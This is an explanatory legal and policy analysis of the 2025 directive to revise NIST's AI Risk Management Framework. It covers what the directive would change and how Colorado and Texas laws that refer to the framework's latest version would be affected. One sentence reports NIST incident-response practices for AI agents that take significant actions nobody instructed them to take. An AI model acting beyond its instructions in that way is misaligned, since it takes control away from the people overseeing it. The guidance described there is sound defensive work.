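# The Trump Administration's 2025 Directive to Revise the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and What It Means for Making the Framework Mandatory

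## The NIST framework and how voluntary guidance becomes binding

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide of about forty pages for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems and want to find, measure and reduce the risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials to laboratories and helps industry agree on technical standards. It cannot fine anyone for ignoring the framework.

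The framework is voluntary, but it can still acquire legal force because legislators, courts and government buyers can adopt it. Those who do then depend on how NIST edits it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST repeats this instruction in a notice above the online edition of its *Executive Summary*.

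### What Congress asked for

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a large defence authorisation law. The law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* that Congress passed that law over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, and described NIST's task as part of a wider push to promote emerging technologies. Congress wanted a common, voluntary method for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, written with industry's help.

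The duty is now in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress gave NIST's director two years to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and told the director to update it periodically in collaboration with public and private organisations. NIST must establish common definitions for twelve aspects of trustworthiness (explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability) and for "other properties" common to all sectors.

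The Act therefore covers fairness and bias. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress told NIST to support standards for testing training data and applications for bias. The section does not mention misinformation, workforce diversity or climate change. Under the Act's plain wording, NIST could drop those three topics without removing anything Congress asked for by name, but a framework that did not define bias would fall short of the Act.

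The Act is thin on procedure. Congress required collaboration, but no public comment period and no fixed interval between updates.

### What version 1.0 contains

NIST released version 1.0 under President Biden on 26 January 2023, about three weeks after the statutory deadline. According to NIST's introductory web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In its list of AI mandates, NIST says the framework also reflects principles from an executive order issued in December 2020, during President Trump's first term.

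In the first part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk means a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST then names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable (the system does the job it is for, and keeps doing it)
- safe (it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment)
- secure and resilient (it withstands attacks and unexpected events)
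- accountable and transparent (people can get information about the system and its outputs)
- explainable and interpretable (people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means)
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It warns that the characteristics can conflict, since techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and it leaves organisations to resolve such conflicts. NIST includes "concerns for equality and equity" under fairness, so what Congress listed can't be cleanly separated from what the White House wants removed. NIST says bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate, for example from an unrepresentative sample.

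The second part, which NIST calls the Core, consists of four functions divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the seven characteristics | 4 | 22 |
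| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them, plans for incidents and shutdown | 4 | 13 |

In Measure 2.11, a typical subcategory, NIST asks only that the organisation assess the fairness and bias problems it found while mapping and record the results. If a bank screens loan applications with an AI model, it might note while mapping that the model could wrongly reject one group of applicants more often than another. Under Measure 2.11, the bank compares the groups' error rates and records the result. Under Manage 1.3, it then chooses a response, and NIST's options range from mitigating the risk to accepting it. NIST doesn't specify a metric, a sample size or a maximum gap in error rates. A bank that found a wide gap, documented it and accepted it would have carried out both subcategories, though fair-lending law might still make it liable.

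NIST deliberately wrote a framework that "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or sector rule sets a limit, the organisation sets its own. Even Measure 2.6, which sounds like the most demanding subcategory, requires the organisation to demonstrate only that its system is safe and that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance it chose. NIST comes nearest to a prohibition when it advises that development and deployment should stop while a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harms are already occurring, but it leaves the developer to judge when risks are unacceptable.

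NIST says explicitly that the Core is not a checklist, and it lets users select subcategories according to their resources. It describes the whole framework as non-prescriptive and "law- and regulation-agnostic".

If a legislature simply ordered companies to comply with the AI RMF, an inspector could check whether policies, test records and named responsible staff exist. But the inspector could not tell from the text alone whether a system was too dangerous to release, or whether a company that had applied 30 of the 72 subcategories had complied. The legislature would have to set the thresholds itself or leave them to a regulator or the courts. It would also be acting without evidence from NIST that the framework reduces harm, because in version 1.0 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities".

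Profiles fill part of the gap by applying the framework to one technology or setting. They are more specific than the framework but equally voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page lists two important ones. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, suggests actions for systems that produce content such as text and images. NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

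### NIST's own rules for changing it

NIST calls the framework a living document. A major revision changes the first number of the version (1.0 to 2.0), and a minor one changes the second (1.0 to 1.1). NIST says it will log the date and content of every change in a version control table. It expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

These rules constrain NIST only lightly. NIST did not define a major revision or promise to keep the text unchanged until the review. In an appendix, NIST states only an aim to update the framework through "an open, transparent process" to which all stakeholders can contribute. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

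The framework's name could change too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in nonstatutory documents. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) explains that the order leaves statutory definitions unchanged and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

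### Degrees of legal force

Voluntary guidance can become binding to different degrees, depending on who has to prove what and on what an organisation loses by not following it.

The mildest way to make the framework binding is a purchasing condition, where a government agency writes into a contract that the supplier must follow it. A company can decline without breaking any law, though it loses the sale. If it signs and then fails to follow the framework, it is in breach of contract.

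Courts can also treat the framework as a factor in judging reasonable care, even without an AI statute. A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and a well-known federal guide is some evidence of what reasonable organisations do. The court weighs the framework with the other evidence, so whether the defendant followed it does not decide the case by itself.

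The framework can decide a case when a statute makes following it an affirmative defence. The legislature creates some other duty and lets a defendant escape liability by proving, for example, that it followed a recognised framework. Nobody has to follow the framework, but a company that does not gives up the protection. Legislators in Colorado and Texas have used this device. The framework is not a checklist, so the strength of the protection depends on how courts read it. A company that selected a third of the subcategories in good faith might have a complete defence or none.

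The strongest way to make the framework binding is a direct legal duty to follow it. A regulator can then punish an organisation for failing to do so, even if no one was harmed. But the regulator has to prove the breach, which is harder because the framework lacks thresholds.

### Fixed and latest-version references

Whichever degree of force they choose, drafters also have to decide which edition they mean. A fixed reference adopts one dated edition, so that later changes have no legal effect. For example:

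> A deployer shall follow NIST AI 100-1, version 1.0, of January 2023.  
> *If NIST deletes Measure 2.11 in version 1.1, the deployer must still evaluate bias.*

A latest-version reference adopts the document as it stands at any time, so that each revision changes the legal standard:

> A deployer shall follow NIST AI 100-1 or any successor document.  
> *If NIST deletes Measure 2.11 in version 1.1, the deployer's duty to evaluate bias ends.*

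Representative Ted Lieu used the second wording in an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), which defined the framework as NIST AI 100-1 "or any successor document".

A law tied to version 1.0 alone would leave out the Generative AI Profile, and the legislature would have to amend the law to cover newer guidance. Referring to the latest version keeps the law current, but it lets whoever directs NIST change the legal standard. If drafters write only "the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", with neither a date nor a successor clause, they leave a court to decide whether they meant a fixed version or the latest one.

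### The cybersecurity precedents

NIST documents on cybersecurity have already become binding on federal agencies, one by presidential order and others by statute.

President Trump made NIST's Cybersecurity Framework binding on federal agencies in May 2017, through the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017). NIST had written it for operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that existing law already made agency heads responsible for their agencies' cybersecurity risk. The order added that each agency head "shall use" the framework, "or any successor document", to manage that risk. Agency heads had 90 days to report which risks they had chosen to accept and how they would implement the framework.

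Under its last clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so agencies answer to the President for their compliance. NIST has since issued version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which the order's successor clause covers without any amendment to the 2017 wording. The order does not require private companies to use the framework, and it remains optional for them. On 2 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a new draft of a version 2.0 profile for semiconductor manufacturers, which it had revised partly to clarify the profile's "voluntary and non-regulatory nature".

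Congress set out a process with more steps for information security standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*, which Congress last rewrote in 2022, NIST develops a standard and submits it to the Secretary of Commerce, who has six months to decide whether to issue it. Standards that set minimum security requirements "shall be compulsory and binding". They cover agencies' systems and those that contractors run for them, but not national security systems. An agency may adopt stricter standards but not weaker ones. A revision by NIST therefore does not change anyone's duties until the Secretary acts on it, whereas under the 2017 order a successor document binds agencies with no further decision.

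Congress also authorized the President to disapprove or modify these standards after determining that this is in the public interest. The Secretary must then rescind or change them immediately. The President cannot delegate the power, and the government must promptly publish notice of its use in the Federal Register. So there is precedent in law for a president overruling NIST on a technical standard.

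The 2020 Act neither gives the President an express power to modify the AI framework nor requires notice when the White House has NIST change it. That omission did little harm while the framework was only advice. But if a legislature required compliance with the latest version of the framework and added no procedure of its own, the White House could change a binding standard by instructing NIST. It would not need the President's personal decision or the published notice that Congress requires for a change to the security standards.

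## What the 2025 directive says, what it would change and what NIST has done

The White House told NIST to edit the framework on 23 July 2025, in its policy document "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online collection of AI laws and policies, contains the full directive: the Department of Commerce, through NIST, should revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The White House set no deadline and did not explain what counts as a reference or say whether NIST should also edit companion documents such as the Generative AI Profile.

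### Legal rank

The directive is one entry in a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". It is neither a statute nor an executive order, and CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the plan's key items are only proposals. President Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to carry out some of these proposals. The orders dealt with data centre permits, exports of American AI technology and "woke AI" in federal purchasing, and none required NIST to revise the framework.

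The directive's lack of legal form has limited effect in practice. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, its director is also an under secretary there, and the Secretary of Commerce answers to the President. NIST writes on its website that the Action Plan "tasked" it with the revision, so it evidently treats the recommendation as an assignment. But because the directive lacks legal form, nobody outside the government has an obvious way to make NIST carry it out, and a later president could abandon it without revoking anything.

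### The deregulatory programme around it

The Action Plan grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. In the order, he gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. He also told senior officials to end the previous administration's measures for regulating advanced AI, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

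President Trump had already rescinded Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023. The Action Plan says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The framework did not depend on the order, since NIST had published version 1.0 nine months earlier under the 2020 Act. However, NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile to carry out the order. The profile is still on NIST's website, but no statute specifically calls for it.

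The plan opens with measures to reduce regulation in general. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back. The Office of Management and Budget would then work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily hinder[s] AI development or deployment". That review covers guidance documents, so it could include even a voluntary framework. The administration would also re-examine investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under President Biden.

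The plan relied mainly on federal funding to influence state laws. Agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would look into whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties. The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but gave no test for deciding which laws are prudent. President Trump was blunter when he announced the plan, telling reporters that the country must have "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

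An administration with these priorities was unlikely to want the framework to become binding, but it did want NIST to do more work on standards. The plan attributed the slow adoption of AI partly to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", and called for NIST to bring industry and researchers together to develop national standards for fields such as healthcare and agriculture.

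The administration's position has since shifted only somewhat. President Trump still rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in a June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But Klare sees that order, and a national security memorandum issued four days later, as signs of a more cautious approach. Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President Vance said in September the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

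### Searching version 1.0 for the three subjects

A word search of version 1.0 finds very little of what the White House wants removed. The words "misinformation" and "disinformation" do not appear, as CSET noted in the week of the plan's release, and neither does "climate". Only diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is mentioned by name, in two places.

One is the heading of the category Govern 3, in which NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. The other is an appendix where NIST lists DEI experts, alongside data scientists and product managers, among the people who might help to design an AI system.

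Related language is more common. In Govern 3.1, NIST calls for decisions about risk to be informed by a team that is diverse in demographics, disciplines and experience. In Map 1.2, it calls for the people who establish a system's context to "reflect demographic diversity" and broad expertise. NIST gives a practical reason for this. It says diverse teams share their ideas and assumptions more openly, which helps reveal problems, though it cites no research for this in the framework.

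The framework's closest reference to climate change is Measure 2.12, under which an organisation assesses and documents the environmental impact of training and managing its models. A developer might record how much electricity and water a training run used. NIST also mentions the energy demands of heavy computing and uses the word "planet" eight times in the running text, usually in a list of things that AI can affect. Climate change is one reason to care about these passages, but so are local pollution and water shortages.

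NIST's Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks. One of them, "information integrity", includes the use of generative AI to produce and spread misinformation and disinformation on a large scale. Environmental impacts and harmful bias are also on the list. The profile therefore contains more of what the White House objected to than the framework does.

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a voluntary companion that suggests actions for each of the framework's subcategories, also mentions DEI. Under Govern 3.1, it suggests policies that encourage AI staff to work with an organisation's existing DEI and accessibility initiatives, according to the copy on the website myctrl.tools.

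### A narrow and a broad reading

NIST could read the directive narrowly and delete only the named words, or read it broadly and also remove the passages on fairness, bias, diverse teams and the environment.

| Passage in version 1.0 | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of Govern 3 (workforce DEI) | New wording | New wording or deletion |
| DEI experts in the appendix | Deletion | Deletion |
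| Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 (diverse teams) | No change | Deletion |
| Fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI | No change | Deletion |
| Measure 2.11 (evaluate fairness and bias) | No change | Deletion |
| Measure 2.12 (assess environmental impact) | No change | Deletion |

On the narrow reading, NIST would keep all 72 subcategories, reword one heading and shorten one list. A company that follows the framework would do almost the same work as before.

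Under the broad reading, NIST would remove four subcategories and one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, fairness. The removal would also affect other parts of the framework that refer to the characteristics. In Govern 1.2, for example, NIST asks organisations to build the characteristics into their policies. Without fairness on the list, Govern 1.2 would cover less, even though its wording stayed the same.

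A bank that screens loan applications with AI would then find no step in the framework for evaluating bias. It might still compare error rates between groups of applicants, because NIST says in its discussion of accuracy that measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. But that comparison would be an optional check on whether the model works, and the framework would no longer prompt the bank to consider whether a gap was unfair.

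NIST would need to edit Govern 3 carefully on either reading. Besides the subcategory on diverse teams, the category contains Govern 3.2, under which organisations define who oversees an AI system and how people and the system divide the work. Govern 3.2 has nothing to do with DEI, but deleting the whole category would remove it too.

It is hard to tell which reading the White House intended. The wording favours the narrow one, since the directive names three subjects and leaves out fairness and bias. But on that reading, two of the three deletions would change nothing in version 1.0. Either the drafters were mistaken about the text, or they were thinking of related passages or of companion documents such as the Generative AI Profile. NIST's versioning rules give some support for including companion documents, because the first digit of the version number covers "the AI RMF and its companion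 documents".

The 2020 Act only partly limits the broad reading. NIST must keep its definitions of fairness and bias, but the Act's list of topics does not stop NIST from deleting Govern 3.1, Map 1.2, Measure 2.12 and the profile's material on information integrity.

Measure 2.11 is the difficult case because Congress asked for definitions and for methods of assessing trustworthiness in general, but did not prescribe a test for bias. NIST could keep the definition, delete the step in which organisations evaluate bias, and argue that it had done what the Act requires. That argument looks weak, since Congress presumably wanted people to use the definitions in assessments. But a court might never hear it, because courts generally review an agency's document only if it has legal consequences, and voluntary guidance has none by itself.

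### The state of the revision

By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the directive, NIST had not announced a finished revision. On its overview page, NIST says that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offers it for download. The online edition carries a similar notice, but NIST has left its opening pages unchanged, including references to the planet and to "inequitable" outcomes. Neither notice includes a draft, a date or an invitation to comment. Some vendors' web pages describe a version 1.1 or 2.0 as already published, which contradicts NIST.

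In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST said that it planned to update the Playbook frequently and review comments twice a year. NIST now says that it will update the Playbook after it has revised the framework.

NIST has continued to build on the framework while it revises the text. Its planned profile for critical infrastructure would point operators of power and water systems, for example, to specific practices for managing AI risks.

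NIST has made more visible progress on another subject in the Action Plan, the handling of AI incidents. It held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and has since published the findings, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. So NIST can act publicly on the Action Plan within months. It isn't clear why the framework is taking longer. NIST may be rewriting much of it, or may have put other work first.

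### The "super intelligence" order

The revised framework may have a different name when it appears. The "SI" in NIST's recent titles comes from the September renaming order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. Dickey explains that the order applies to agencies' websites, reports, correspondence and policy documents.

The order renames AI but, for now, keeps the existing statutory definition. A simple loan-scoring model therefore counts as "super intelligence" in a federal document, although researchers normally use that term for systems far more capable than people. Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that President Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November. Dickey adds that the adviser's proposals must also address possible changes to statutes that now refer to AI.

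NIST quickly adopted the new vocabulary. The October practices refer to its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is preparing a guide to AI and cybersecurity called the *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST also uses the new term for events from before the order, including the May workshop.

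The order exempts existing documents, including version 1.0, but a revised version would be a new document, so NIST would presumably have to put "super intelligence" in its title. If a statute referred to the framework only by its present name, lawyers could then argue over whether the statute covered the new version. A clause extending the statute to successor versions would largely avoid that argument.

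### Free speech and the objections

The White House placed the directive in the plan's section on protecting free speech and "American values". It argues that AI will shape how people learn, work and consume media, so developers should build it with free expression in mind and government policy should not interfere with that goal.

They do not explain how this applies to NIST, but the argument is presumably that if a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, companies that follow its advice will look for and suppress content they judge to be false, which will sometimes include claims that are merely disputed or unpopular. On this reasoning, the agency would have encouraged private companies to restrict speech that the government itself could not lawfully restrict.

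This argument has some force against the Generative AI Profile, and would have more if a law made the profile binding. It carries little weight against version 1.0, which never mentions misinformation. CSET raised this objection, although it also described early reaction to the whole plan as largely positive.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), one of the President's executive orders describes DEI as a destructive ideology that distorts facts about race and sex and so makes AI less reliable. This objection concerns the accuracy of what models produce, whereas Govern 3 is mostly about who takes part in assessing risks. A supporter of the directive could argue against Govern 3 more simply by saying that NIST offers no evidence that demographically diverse teams find more risks, and that a company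 can test a model for bias without changing whom it hires.

The free-speech argument doesn't justify removing references to climate change, because recording how much electricity a company used to train a model restricts nobody's speech. A better argument for deleting Measure 2.12 would be that Congress asked for a framework about trustworthy systems, and a system's energy use doesn't help a customer decide whether to trust it.

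The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also questioned the premise behind the plan's deregulation, arguing that the United States "has little red tape to remove" compared with the European Union and, in some respects, even China. The point is especially strong for a voluntary framework, since a company that disliked Govern 3 could always ignore it. Supporters can reply that federal advice influences courts, buyers and legislators even when nobody has to follow it. That is true, but it means that deleting a passage can influence them too.

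The plan does call for the government to deal with some kinds of false or slanted AI output. It calls for giving courts tools against fabricated evidence, and it asks NIST to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These proposals are compatible with objecting to federal advice about misinformation, because forged evidence and foreign propaganda are narrower targets than false statements in general. But NIST would need to preserve that distinction when it edits, because removing every passage about false content from the Generative AI Profile would also remove advice that helps companies deal with forgeries.

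The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) concluded that companies that have relied on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect themselves against the risks that NIST stops mentioning. They could keep using version 1.0, but customers or regulators may expect them to follow the current edition.

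## State laws that rely on the framework: Colorado and Texas

The AI laws that Colorado and Texas passed both refer to the latest version of a NIST document rather than a fixed one. So far, neither reference has had much effect. Colorado replaced its law before anyone enforced it, and the new law does not mention NIST. Texas's law is in force, but it refers to the Generative AI Profile rather than the main framework, and only in one branch of a defence.

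### What Colorado enacted in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. A company that used such a system (a deployer) had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age.

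Deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable considering "the guidance and standards set forth in the latest version" of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation) or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. That other framework had to be at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements. The attorney general could designate further frameworks.

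The act therefore required a deployer to have a programme that was reasonable in light of the framework, the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. It didn't require anyone to carry out all 72 of the framework's subcategories. Companies with fewer than fifty full-time employees were exempt from the programme requirement if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

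In a lawsuit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the whole section on deployers and with the attorney general's rules. Besides the risk programme, that section required annual impact assessments, notices to consumers and a chance to appeal. The attorney general could rebut the presumption with evidence.

The framework played a more direct part in an affirmative defence, which required a company to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing, and otherwise comply with a recognised framework. For the risk programme, the drafters had listed NIST's framework *or* ISO/IEC 42001, but for the defence they listed the latest version of NIST's framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001. Read literally, a company that followed only NIST's framework could have had an adequate programme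 and still failed to qualify for the defence on that basis. The company also had to prove that it qualified, which would have been hard because NIST's framework is not a checklist.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The presumption and the defence applied only in the attorney general's suits, so neither would have helped a company if a rejected loan applicant sued it under another law.

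### How Colorado dropped the reference

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June in a special session in August 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in court in April 2026, as Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement with an order that Scace described as a temporary restraining order in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

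On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the 2024 provisions with narrower ones. Legislators removed every reference to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, along with the affirmative defence. A state work group had already proposed dropping the duty to have a risk management policy. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* gives the AI RMF as the example for such a policy.

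Under the new act, a deployer must tell consumers when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad for the consumer, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The consumer can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first one "was pretty aggressive".

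The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but legislators did not otherwise move the 2024 act's starting date of 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the clause on the latest version of the framework has been law for about five months and has a few weeks left. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) nonetheless wrote that the 2024 act will not take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan called it "never implemented" in *A view from DC* (2026). This makes little practical difference. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the 2024 act over the summer while the new one was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

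Colorado now controls its own text, but the dispute over what that text should require has moved to the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), objected to a presumption in the October draft that a system's output about a person materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw the output and decided consistently with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently.

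Colorado's legislators required the attorney general to take written comments and hold a public hearing before adopting such rules. Congress did not require NIST to do either before revising the framework, so a Colorado business has a firmer right to be heard on a proposed rule than on a change to the framework.

### What Texas enacted in 2025

Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) on 22 June 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026.

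Texas prohibits particular uses of AI, most of them defined by intent, but does not require companies to have a risk management programme. For example, a company may not deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A worse result for one group, known as a disparate impact, is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

NIST's work becomes relevant only when the attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the act, sues someone. A defendant escapes liability if it discovered its own violation through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on internal review needs a risk framework. It must substantially comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, which the act names by its full title, or with another nationally or internationally recognised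 framework.

The defence also matters less because Texas gives companies time to correct violations. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time and documents what it did. The defence is therefore useful mainly for violations that a company did not or could not cure. It can still be valuable, because the penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000.

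Unlike version 1.0, the profile covers misinformation. If NIST deleted that material, a company could substantially comply with the profile while doing nothing about false content. The company's defence would be easier to prove, but the act's prohibitions would stay the same. None of them bans false information in general.

NIST could also withdraw the profile. A court would then have to decide whether the last published edition was still "the most recent version". Companies could avoid that dispute by using another recognised framework. Texas does not require the alternative to be as strict as the profile, and version 1.0 of the AI RMF would probably qualify.

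### What a revision would do to a lender

Suppose a mortgage company with 400 employees based its risk programme on version 1.0 of the framework in 2025. (The example is not a bank because both legislatures made special provision for banks that already follow banking rules.) Under Govern 3, the company set up a diverse team to review its loan-scoring model and decided which employees can overrule the model. Under Measure 2.11, it compares how often the model wrongly rejects applicants from different groups. NIST then publishes a new edition without Govern 3 or Measure 2.11.

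The effect depends on how the state's legislators referred to the framework:

| Wording of the law | Standard after the revision | If the lender stops comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | The new edition | It still follows the framework |
| Version 1.0 only | Version 1.0 | It has a weaker claim to follow the framework |
| Equivalent frameworks accepted | Whichever qualifying framework it uses | It depends on that framework and the test for equivalence |

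If the law referred to the latest version of the framework, the lender could drop both sets of checks on the day NIST published the new edition. It could also keep them, since a shorter framework would not forbid extra work. But it would have to check the new edition for additions as well as deletions, and it would have no time to adapt to them unless the legislature had provided a transition period.

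Timing could also cause a dispute. Suppose the lender stopped comparing groups in March, NIST deleted Measure 2.11 in June, and the attorney general sued in September. Colorado's law requires that a company "is otherwise in compliance with" the latest version, but does not specify the date as of which a court should judge compliance. The lender would argue for September and the attorney general for March.

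Even so, the deletions would have changed less under Colorado's 2024 act than the phrase "latest version" suggests. The act separately required every risk programme to identify, document and mitigate risks of algorithmic discrimination, and it required the lender to check at least once a year that each system was not causing such discrimination. NIST could not change those duties. A state that wants to use the latest technical guidance can protect itself by writing the duties it cares about most into the statute.

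With a fixed reference to version 1.0, the lender's legal position would stay the same, but following that version might get harder as NIST updates the Playbook and suppliers write their documentation to match the new edition. If a neighbouring state's law referred to the latest version, the lender would have to track both editions.

A clause that accepts equivalent frameworks means the lender does not have to rely on NIST's revised version. It could move to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST cannot edit, or argue that version 1.0 is still a recognised framework even though NIST has replaced it. Under Colorado's test, a substitute had to be at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, most of which concerned discrimination, so a framework with nothing on bias would probably have failed. Texas has no such test, so a lender there could choose a recognised framework that hardly mentions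 bias and still use the internal-review defence.

### Anti-discrimination law still applies

Federal law prohibits the lender from discriminating, regardless of these clauses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and the Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination in mortgage lending. NIST cannot change either statute by editing its framework.

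In 2026, Colorado's legislators wrote that complying with the new act is no defence to a claim under any other law, and that using an automated system does not excuse discrimination. A court can hold both a lender and the developer of its scoring model liable under state anti-discrimination law, and must divide fault between them. Neither company can use an indemnity clause to shift liability for its own acts, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product.

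If NIST deleted Measure 2.11, the lender would therefore lose a prompt to look for discrimination but would still be liable for it. A sensible lender would keep measuring, because otherwise it might first learn of a gap from a plaintiff's expert.

Intentional discrimination is plainly unlawful, but the law is less settled on unintentional gaps. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as they could. State officials and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims where the law allows them, but a lender that faces less federal enforcement has less reason to test for unintentional gaps. Advice such as Measure 2.11 therefore has more influence on whether it tests.

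### The objection to delegated lawmaking

A law that refers to the framework's latest version can also raise a constitutional problem. State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and critics say that legislators who adopt future editions, which they cannot have considered, hand that power to whoever writes them.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted this objection in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A state law required doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA), a private body. A rating below 50 per cent could move a worker from total to partial disability status, which limits how long payments last. The guide was in its fourth edition when the law was passed, but the AMA had issued a sixth by the time a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz.

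A lower court had tried to save the law by reading it as a reference to the older edition. The Supreme Court instead struck down the whole provision, finding that legislators had given the AMA no policy to follow and no limit on how it could change the ratings. The court also said that legislators may adopt standards that already exist, and in 2018 they wrote a specific printing of the sixth edition into a new law.

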